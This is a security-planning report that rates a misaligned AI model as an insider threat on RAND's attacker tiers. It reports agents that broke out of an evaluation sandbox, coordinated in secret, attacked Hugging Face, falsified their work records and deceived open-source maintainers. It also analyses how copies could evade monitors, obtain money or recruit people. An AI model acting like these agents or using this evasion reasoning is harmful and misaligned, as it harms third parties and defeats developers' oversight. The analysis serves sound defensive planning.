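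A developer can't count on a model lacking knowledge of how it is monitored. Companies publish accounts of their monitoring, and later models may train on them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also uses Claude to automate safety audits. A model that helps write or run a monitor will have as much knowledge of that monitor as of any other code. The developer therefore largely controls how far a model's knowledge of the monitoring falls short of its knowledge of the code.

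### How human and AI insiders differ

Martin and Mercer apply a single definition of an insider to people and AI systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They reduce insider risk to authorised access combined with actions that can damage national security, and they count "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access. On this basis, they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. This claim is also relevant to which tier a model belongs in.

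The claim holds for the damage, since a leaked document does the same harm whoever leaks it, but it holds less well for the measures employers use against human insiders, because most of them are aimed at the person.

A developer makes its model, so it has far more influence over the model's character than an employer has over the people it hires, though evidently not full control. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A model whose training gave it an unintended aim, by contrast, would already have that aim when it was deployed. Models can also change later, for example when staff modify their standing instructions or when an outsider interferes with them.

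Vetting staff can include checks on criminal records and debts, which have no direct equivalent for a model. Martin and Mercer suggest testing a model's honesty and reliability before granting it access, and they note that an evaluator can run far more tests on a model than any job applicant would tolerate. But OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the behaviour that later appeared in long sessions. This supports Pistillo and colleagues' advice to test models in the setting where they will work and to keep monitoring them afterwards, rather than relying on a single initial approval.

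Personnel officers watch for motives such as money troubles and resentment. The OpenAI model showed neither and still broke its limits in pursuit of a task. Martin and Mercer warn against reading intent into such behaviour, since what looks like calculated deceit may come from an ambiguous instruction. The cause makes little difference to the immediate damage, but it affects what a developer should do next. Clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding but would not correct a hidden aim.

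**Deterrence.** Employees fear losing their jobs or going to prison. Martin and Mercer apply deterrence to outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI model, but they offer no way to deter the model itself. Nobody has settled whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable for its actions. Threatening a model could even backfire. In the *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, facing replacement was one of the conditions under which models resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts.

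The closest equivalent to firing a model is withdrawing its permissions. Pistillo and colleagues call this the "revocation of system authorities" and want organisations to link it to defined warning signs. In some ways it works better than firing a person, because a developer can withdraw a permission from every session at once and the model doesn't leave with what it knows. However, any code and notes the model wrote stay in place, and the developer still relies on it. An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer described a model the company had paused as "a well loved system" whose removal slowed the company's own work. OpenAI restored the model's access after retraining it, even though it had evaded a security scanner, which few employers would forgive in a person.

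Pistillo and colleagues add that models may pose a higher risk than people, because existing insider programmes were built for humans and leave models out. Whether they do depends on the organisation. If Anthropic's description is accurate, it checks every action its agents take and observes them more closely than almost any employee. But according to Gioino, Alan Chan of the research group GovAI told reporters that AI companies often run models internally before putting internal safeguards in place. A planner would need to know which description fits a system before deciding whether the model or an employee poses the greater risk.

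## How many copies, and how skilled

RAND measures the size of an operation in people, with 10 in OC3, 100 in OC4 and 1,000 in OC5. An AI insider has copies instead, possibly thousands, so a planner needs to know how many people those copies are equivalent to. Working hours give a rough first estimate.

### Converting copies into people

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An agent that runs without a break works as many hours as 4.2 employees, so 1,000 agents work as many hours as 4,200 employees. It would take 238 agents to match the hours of OC5's 1,000 people, and 24 to match those of OC4's 100.

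Large developers run many more agents than this. Mint reported about 30,000 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they never paused, they would work as many hours as 126,000 employees. But agents at Anthropic are idle for about 80 per cent of their session time, so each would be active for 33.6 hours a week, and together they would match about 25,200 employees. A misaligned model would also have to keep up with its assigned work to avoid suspicion, but if it could divert 4 per cent of those active hours, it would still have the working time of about 1,000 people.

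An hour of an agent's work may achieve more or less than an hour of a person's, and copies can get in each other's way. A fuller estimate of the workforce, E, is:

E = N × (h / 40) × q × u

- **N** is the number of agents.
- **h** is the number of hours each agent works in a week.
- **q** is the value of an agent's hour compared with an hour of a skilled person's work.
- **u** is the share of the work that remains useful after duplication, shared mistakes and poor coordination.

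For 1,000 agents that never stop, N × (h / 40) is 4,200. If q and u are both 0.5, E is 1,050, which meets the OC5 headcount. If q is 0.3 and u is 0.5, E is 630, which is short of OC5 but more than six times the OC4 figure. E falls below 1,000 people only if q and u together reduce the total by more than 76 per cent. These values of q and u are guesses, and q could be above 1 for tasks such as reading large amounts of code, which agents do much faster than people.

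This formula treats a lack of skill as slowness, which is only sometimes right. A model that takes three tries to write a working program can make up for it with more hours. But if the model can't do a step in the attack at all, more hours may never get it past that step. Skill therefore needs its own comparison with RAND's tiers.

The developer can also stop every copy at once, which no one can do to the staff of an intelligence agency. This doesn't reduce E while the agents are running, but it limits how long the attacker can count on having them. It only helps if the developer realises that the copies need to be stopped.

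### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The best evidence on how copies work together comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises reconstructing the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

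OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit one specified vulnerability in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a supposedly isolated environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

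About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

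Measured in working hours, this attack was smaller than the number of agents suggests. Its busiest phase lasted about 21 hours, from the early morning of 11 July to about 01:30 on 12 July. Even if all 700 agents had worked throughout, the total would be 14,700 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. Ten people could do that much work in a little over eight months, roughly the scale of an OC3 operation. The agents did it in less than a day, which left the defenders far less time to respond.

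### How well the copies worked together

The agents developed a hierarchy without OpenAI telling them to. The agent that started the message board later handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the newer agent.

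By pooling their work, the agents reached milestones that the investigators believe even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. One reason was that some agents near the end of their budgets were willing to try things that might ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on reluctant agents to do this.

Coordination also caused problems like those of a hastily assembled human team. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and the first mailbox never received a message. Agents could veto an action or ask others to hold off, but some ignored these requests, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before it went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and triggered an unintended response, after which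 at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. Of the 5,855 files the investigators identified on the message board, 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted.

The agents' biggest mistake was one they shared. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. They didn't submit those answers because they believed the scoring system would read the record of their work and reject anyone who had cheated. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have achieved perfect scores straight away. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The agents had the same training and had drawn the same conclusion from the benchmark's published description, so additional copies added labour but very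 little independent judgement.

The incident suggests that u in the formula was well below 1 but high enough for large joint projects to succeed. A more precise estimate would be hard to defend. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

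### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing. The table combines the dates in the two reports.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down an internal service. Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it and take it offline. |
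| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. |

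OpenAI took 11 days to detect suspicious activity after its agents had reached the internet, and another day to connect them with Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already shut them out. The alert on 19 July was triggered by other agent activity inside OpenAI, not by the activity involving Hugging Face, so OpenAI might otherwise have taken longer to make the connection.

Detection also didn't always lead anyone to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In June, responders correctly linked the activity to an evaluation and an improvised message board but let the run continue. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication wasn't apparent to its incident response leaders at the time. Planners estimating the chance of detection should therefore count only detections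 that staff would understand and act on.

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified. Stopping the copies also didn't undo what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had already found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

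Losing many copies at once can still cripple a joint operation. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running, including all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues had identified in the attack. They think an outside process probably killed these agents, rather than all of them running out of budget at once. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply and had already died down by the time the company locked out the remaining agents. If the investigators are right, this outside process slowed the attack more than any of OpenAI's security alerts did, although nobody intended it as a defence.

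These agents began in a test environment without privileged access. They spent much of their effort on reaching the internet and obtaining administrator rights, and some of this activity triggered alerts. An AI insider might receive similar access as part of its job, and could then do more damage with the same skill while attracting less attention.

The conditions of the test also made an attack more likely. The agents were given hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and most ran on a model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents. In a preliminary experiment afterwards, OpenAI found that agents running with the instructions and software it uses in its products were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. The incident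 is therefore better evidence of what copies can do together than of how often they would do it.

### What parallel attempts do to the odds

Copies can help an attacker even if they never cooperate, because only one of them may need to succeed. Let s be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If N attempts are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the chance that the others succeed, they all fail with probability (1 − s)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^N.

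More attempts also give the developer more chances to notice. If it detects each attempt with probability p, the chance that it detects none of N attempts is (1 − p)^N. The table uses s = 0.1 per cent and p = 1 per cent. The last column multiplies the two results, assuming that success and detection are independent.

| Attempts (N) | At least one succeeds | Developer detects none | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
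| 1 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 37% | 3.5% |
| 700 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

If an attack has a one in a thousand chance of working on each attempt, 700 attempts, about the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, give it an even chance of working at least once. But the attacker is almost certain to be detected along the way. If it has to succeed and stay hidden throughout, its chance is highest, at about 3.5 per cent, with about 95 attempts. Further attempts lower that chance because they add more risk of detection than chance of success.

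If the attacker makes its attempts one after another and needs only one success before the first detection, its chance rises to about 9 per cent at most, however many copies there are, because each attempt is ten times as likely to be detected as to succeed. A developer could roughly halve this chance by doubling its detection rate.

### Why copies of one model are not independent

All copies of a model have the same weights, so an obstacle that stops one may stop them all, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model's abilities suit a particular target, and that if they do, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. Otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1 per cent, as in the table, but 700 attempts now give a 10 per cent chance of at least one success instead of 50 per cent, because nine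 times out of ten the model's abilities don't suit the target and more attempts don't help.

The same dependence helps the attacker avoid detection. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer's monitor can recognise the model's method. If it can, it catches each attempt with a probability of 10 per cent, and otherwise it catches none. The average detection rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance that all 700 attempts escape notice rises from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent.

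These examples are extreme, but whenever copies share a strength or weakness that the planner doesn't know about, the formula for independent attempts overstates both the chance of success and the chance of detection. The effect on detection can matter more. In this example, if the two uncertainties are unrelated, the chance of succeeding without ever being noticed is 9 per cent, about 200 times the figure in the table, so a developer shouldn't assume that a thousand copies are bound to be detected.

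The July incident offers some evidence that the copies made similar decisions. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their task. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. A human conspiracy of this size would be hard to keep secret. If each of 700 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.1 per cent.

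In practice, however, the agents had different tasks, budgets and histories, which affected what they did. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. This variation makes the attempts more independent, so one of many copies is more likely to find something the others missed.

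Communication between agents creates a different kind of dependence, which raises the chance of success. The formula for independent attempts leaves this out. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later discovered a way to extract data from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the discovery and posted it, hundreds switched to the attack. They didn't each have to find the weakness, so one lucky attempt improved the odds of all the later ones.

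A large number of copies can also attract attention even if a monitor wouldn't recognise them individually. On 4 July, the volume of agent traffic brought down OpenAI's internal service, which led to an investigation. Similar copies can all escape detection through the same gap in monitoring, but once the developer recognises the method in one copy, it knows what to look for in the others. OpenAI has since searched the records of millions of earlier runs for similar behaviour.

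### How skilled the newest models are

Greater skill raises s directly, and a modest improvement can be worth hundreds of extra copies. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. A pre-release version of Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be 97 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

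These percentages reflect both ability and inclination. A run in which Astra could have completed the attack but stayed within its task counts the same as a failed attempt, so a model set on attacking could succeed more often. On the other hand, OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off. A simulated network is also easier to attack than a live one if no security staff are watching it and able to cut the attacker off.

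OpenAI's own assessment supports this. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a high-level goal. Many OC3 groups would probably fail both tests.

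The rating is still a company's judgement of its own product, and it describes what the model could do without restrictions. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but an AI insider might not, depending on where it runs. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often run without the safeguards it uses in its products, so results with the safeguards off may be more relevant for a model in a research environment.

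The Hugging Face incident tested the agents' skill against a real company's defences, including staff who locked them out on 13 July. The agents found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a commercial product that OpenAI ran internally, and others in Hugging Face's systems. They also used passwords and access keys that people had left on the public internet, which much less skilled attackers also do.

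Their stealth was poor by comparison. They caused an outage, left their messages where investigators could later read them, and often tried to get around automated checks but rarely accounted for human observers. They tried to falsify the records of their own work, and at least 96 transcripts contain clear evidence that they succeeded. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests aimed at the scoring system rather than at people, but the team can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

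### Headcount and expertise at OC5

None of these results shows what RAND requires for OC5, which is expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. Benchmarks usually need known answers. ExploitGym, for example, specifies the vulnerability in advance, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can exploit weaknesses somebody else has found. Discovering a zero-day shows more, but skilled people outside the top intelligence agencies also do this, often with well-known techniques. Outside researchers can't compare a model with the agencies' best methods because those methods are secret.

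Planners have two reasons not to rely on this gap. Models are improving quickly, and a developer's unreleased model may already be more capable than any publicly tested one. An AI insider's access can also make up for missing skill, so a lack of OC5 expertise matters less on systems the AI can already access.

Testers could examine that combination directly by giving a model the permissions it has at work and measuring what it can do with them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which areas of AI security deserved attention. Threat models and adversarial tests for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell security testing, but independent reviewers checked its recommendations for bias.

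Headcount is the easiest OC5 criterion for an AI insider to meet, and expertise is the hardest. A few hundred busy agents can supply the hours of 1,000 people, but adding copies of a model doesn't give it a skill it lacks. If a planner enters the 25,200 employees' worth of hours at Anthropic without any discount, the attacker exceeds OC5 on people and no longer has an upper-bound tier. Its lower-bound tier stays the same because that depends on the attacker's weakest criterion.

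## What a model lacks without money or a body

An AI insider might work as many hours as a thousand people but be unable to pay anyone or handle physical objects. Many of the attacks on RAND's list require money or a body, so a developer may have fewer attacks to defend against than that amount of labor would suggest. The number depends on whether the model can get a person or a machine to act for it.

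### Sorting the attack categories

Gekker and colleagues give three examples of things an agent can't do without human help: plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door, or read a password written in a notebook. They recommend a systematic catalogue of the attacks that only agents can carry out and those that only people can. The table below is a simple version of such a catalogue, based on RAND's 38 attack vectors. The sorting is this report's own, and RAND's experts did not score AI models.

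- **Open:** the model can do its part of the attack with software and written messages.
- **Indirect:** a person, or a device the model controls, has to do something physical or grant something the model can't take for itself.
- **Closed:** the attack needs money, force or official power that a helpful individual is unlikely to have.

| Category | Open | Indirect | Closed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
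| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | 1 | The model can look for vulnerabilities but can't order others to report theirs |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 0 | Phishing, password guessing and searches for exposed keys need only a computer |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | The targets are code and secret keys, though some attacks take rare skill |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 0 | 0 | The model can search for forgotten copies and wrong settings |
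| AI-specific vectors | 5 | 0 | 0 | These attacks use code, prompts and queries |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 0 | 3 | 0 | Something has to cross a gap between networks, pick up a signal or listen |
| Unauthorised physical access | 0 | 4 | 3 | One person can carry in a device, but armed raids and laboratory attacks on chips take an organisation |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 0 | The model can attack suppliers' software, though not the manufacture of their hardware |
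| Human intelligence | 0 | 3 | 2 | The model can persuade or threaten people but can't employ recruits or invest in companies |
| **Total** | **22** | **10** | **6** | |

The model can therefore attempt 22 of the vectors, more than half, without money or a body. It might still fail, since many of them require skill, and the number of vectors open to it doesn't measure their share of the risk. The six closed to it are mostly methods used by states and large organisations, such as a military takeover of a data centre.

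Some of the choices are debatable. RAND's vector of "direct access to zero-days at scale" refers to powers like China's, whose law requires people to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state. A model has no such power, but one that found zero-days quickly might build up a large stock. Reading leaked signals usually takes equipment near the target, but RAND also cites research in which information leaked between parts of the same multi-processor system. An agent running on such a system might be able to collect that information with software alone.

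Whether an AI insider can exploit a carelessly stored password depends on where the employee stored it. In a survey that RAND cites, 57 per cent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 49 per cent saved them in unprotected documents. An AI insider can't see the sticky notes, but it could find the documents with an ordinary file search.

### Computing power as a budget

A model without a bank account still uses its developer's computing power whenever it runs. Developers usually price this by the token. At an assumed $20 per million output tokens, 1,000 agents that each write a million tokens a day would use $140,000 of computing power in a week. They would pass $1 million, the limit for an OC3 operation, in a little over seven weeks. In a year they would use about $7.3 million, which is most of an OC4 budget.

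The model can use this computing power for labour such as reading, writing and testing. But it has no money to bribe a guard or to buy equipment or zero-days, and neither the guard nor the sellers would accept tokens instead.

Labour can replace some purchases. According to RAND, a single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. At the assumed token price, a $100,000 zero-day costs as much as five days of work by the 1,000 agents. If they are skilled enough to find an equivalent vulnerability in that time, they don't need to buy one. RAND also mentions a $400-a-month phishing service that can get past multifactor authentication. A capable agent could write the phishing messages itself and perhaps build the rest of the service.

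When placing the model on RAND's scale, a budget close to zero is more accurate than the $140,000 a week. A planner who has already converted copies into people would count the same resource twice by also entering it as money. On a strict reading, a budget near zero is below even the $1,000 in OC1's definition, which leaves the model without a lower-bound tier. The lower bound is therefore of little use to a planner here, because the model could still carry out attacks far beyond an amateur's ability.

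Metering lets the developer withdraw this resource, whereas a company can't take away a criminal gang's savings. The developer can give each task a token allowance and cut off any agent that exceeds it, even if nobody suspects that agent. But metering works poorly against small diversions. If the 1,000 agents spent 4 per cent of their tokens on aims of their own, the cost would be $5,600 a week, which could easily pass for normal variation in a weekly bill of $140,000. Metering would also miss an unauthorised internal run, in which a model runs on its developer's own computers without permission or monitoring.

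A model might also acquire money. RAND describes attackers who exploited vulnerabilities in Ray, a framework for running AI workloads, and used the computers they took over to mine cryptocurrency. In a 2018 case, someone hid Bitcoin-stealing code in a popular software package, and users downloaded the package 8 million times before anyone noticed. Neither attack required physical presence. A skilled model with an internet connection could try the same, although each extra step would give the developer another chance to catch it. Some developers might also let agents make purchases as part of their work. Unless a developer controls a model's accounts and outside connections, it can't assume that the model has no money.

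### Finding someone to act

The equipment for a physical attack can be very cheap. RAND's examples include an $80 USB drive that types commands into any computer it is plugged into, and a $180 cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control. A model has no body, so it would need a person to plug these devices in.

Human attackers can solve this problem with money. RAND says capable adversaries can hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to themselves. But it also explains that recruits don't always need to be paid or to know whom they are helping. An attacker can claim to be anyone and adapt the story to the listener's beliefs. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to a plan that supposedly slows it down. A model that can send messages could use the same method, and it would have a strong reason to hide what it is.

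An AI insider may not need to recruit anyone if staff already do physical work on request. An agent that can open maintenance tickets could ask a technician to reconnect a cable or swap a drive, and the technician might see nothing unusual in the request. RAND describes a similar trick by outside attackers, who disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will hurriedly connect debugging equipment to a system meant to stay isolated. An agent that maintains the service could cause the fault and then recommend the repair.

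A model also doesn't need money to make threats. An agent that reads staff emails might find a damaging secret, and models in the *Agentic Misalignment* experiments resorted to blackmail in that situation. A model can't carry out a threat of violence, but it can reveal a secret if it can send messages.

A model doesn't always need a person to cooperate. One expert told RAND that certain classified networks, which are meant to have no connection to the internet, had about 300 unintended communications a year. A model could wait for such an accident.

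### The Institute's live-internet tests

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The test compared two simulated networks on which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

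Agents took 19 actions outside the task on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

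The agent also sent messages and files to strangers to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One recipient became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, but it says the margin between success and failure was sometimes small and the outcome depended on people being careful.

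The set-up encouraged some of this behaviour. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs, agents went beyond the task even though they had all the instructions needed for the intended solution.

AISI is unsure how far the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent had decided that two unrelated developers were part of the exercise because of a few coincidences, such as a term that appeared in both a developer's email address and the test network's records. The last version of its malicious code would have worked only inside the test network because it relied on an address there, but earlier versions could have harmed real users. But Transformer's *What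 the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that the agent continued at one stage after recognising that it was on "real GitHub".

The tests are therefore weak evidence that a model would knowingly harm strangers, but better evidence that it may deceive people to get past a technical obstacle, even if nobody has suggested it. They provide little evidence of how often such deception would work, because the main attempt failed and targeted someone whose role includes checking strangers' code.

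### How persuasive models are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can persuade people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

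Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the model by about 21p.

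Much of the models' advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second and made far more factual claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants also rated the slower models as more humanlike.

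A model posing as a human colleague would persuade better with long, instant replies, but those would also look suspicious. At human speed, it could still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, which is probably enough for many purposes. A model that staff already know is an AI could reply at full speed.

Helping a model attack an employer is very different from giving 21p to charity. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, and they gave up little or nothing by agreeing with their partner. They were also strangers to the persuaders, whereas an employee might ask a trusted colleague about an odd request. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive model may not be able to reach its target at all, because many messaging systems require logins and identity checks. This is less of an obstacle for an AI insider whose job already includes messaging staff.

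The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, after about four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. This fading would hinder a model that needed an accomplice for a year much more than one that needed somebody to plug in a cable that afternoon.

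A model may be most likely to use persuasion for something that involves no physical act, such as getting a reviewer to approve its change or an administrator to give it broader permissions. Such requests are routine, and the person may have only a few minutes to consider each one. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate in the study, so a reviewer who relies on the model's own explanation has little protection against false claims.

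### A state or criminal sponsor

A foreign state or a crime syndicate could give a misaligned model everything it lacks, including money, equipment and people who can enter a building. In return, the model could offer access to the developer's systems and knowledge of them. A planner would have to rate the two as one attacker, using the larger of their amounts for each resource. If the sponsor ran an OC4 operation, the pair would have at least OC4 resources of every kind, as would a researcher recruited by a state agency.

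Gekker and colleagues consider several ways outsiders might direct a developer's agents. For example, a criminal group could gain a lasting foothold by hiding instructions in text that an agent reads. A model hijacked in this way gives the developer many of the same problems as an AI insider, though it isn't one. Ordinary malicious software often has to contact its controller for orders, and defenders watch for that traffic. Gekker and colleagues note that an agent might be able to choose its next steps without making contact.

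A voluntary partnership with a state would be harder to arrange. The model would need a way to send messages out, and neither side would have much reason to trust the other. The state could suspect that the developer had set a trap, and the model couldn't easily check who was answering. AISI's agents easily contacted strangers once they had open internet access, and one of them used the anonymity network Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. But looking for help with a task is much easier than making a deal with an intelligence service.

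Sponsorship is plausible enough to plan for, but it is better to treat it as a separate scenario than to place every misaligned model in the same tier as the strongest state. Otherwise, a developer would have to prepare for armed break-ins whenever it gave an agent access to its code.

### Weaknesses no human attacker has

An AI insider normally runs on its target's machines, so the developer can stop it during an attack. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

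Noticing the problem took longer. The agents had started behaving this way on 25 July, three days before the alert. Transformer compared the incidents that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer and found that detection took at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months.

Defenders also have a record of what the model did. After stopping the agents, AISI used automated tools and expert readers to search all 122 runs for anything similar. Investigators of a human conspiracy rarely have such complete records. But a model with enough access could alter its records, so they are most useful when the developer keeps them out of its reach.

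The developer can also put many copies of the model in the same situation, each with no memory of earlier attempts. If the model misbehaved in 1 per cent of trials and the trials were independent, the developer would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 300 trials (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

This method depends on the copies treating the trial as real. If the model recognises a test and behaves well, the defender may learn nothing from 300 trials. But AISI's main agent apparently mistook real developers for part of an exercise, which suggests that a model can also mistake a test for a real situation. That uncertainty helps the defender, because a misaligned model can't be sure whether an unguarded password is an opportunity or a trap.

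Once the developer understands the behaviour, it can retrain the model, which no employer can do with a disloyal employee. Retraining may not work, however. The models in AISI's tests had already received training meant to make them follow their developers' intentions, and those developers' published rules forbid deception. A model might also learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The developer would need to test the new version as carefully as the old one.

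Gekker and colleagues add that a developer running its own model controls the hardware, the network and the software around the model. The developer has fewer privacy obligations towards its own agents than a commercial data centre has towards its customers, and it can inspect the agents' network traffic.

The developer would lose most of these advantages if the model exfiltrated its weights. The developer could still study and retrain its own copy but could no longer pause or watch the stolen one. The stolen copy would lose its logins and the developer's computing power, so it would need someone else to provide and pay for machines.

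## Where published frameworks place a misaligned model

Security researchers disagree about what kind of attacker a misaligned model is. Some treat it as an insider, like any disloyal employee. Others treat it as a new class of insider, a mixture of insider and outsider, an attacker whose strength varies from model to model, or a failure with no outside enemy behind it. These descriptions don't translate directly into RAND's five categories, so a planner who wants a tier has to infer one.

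### An ordinary insider

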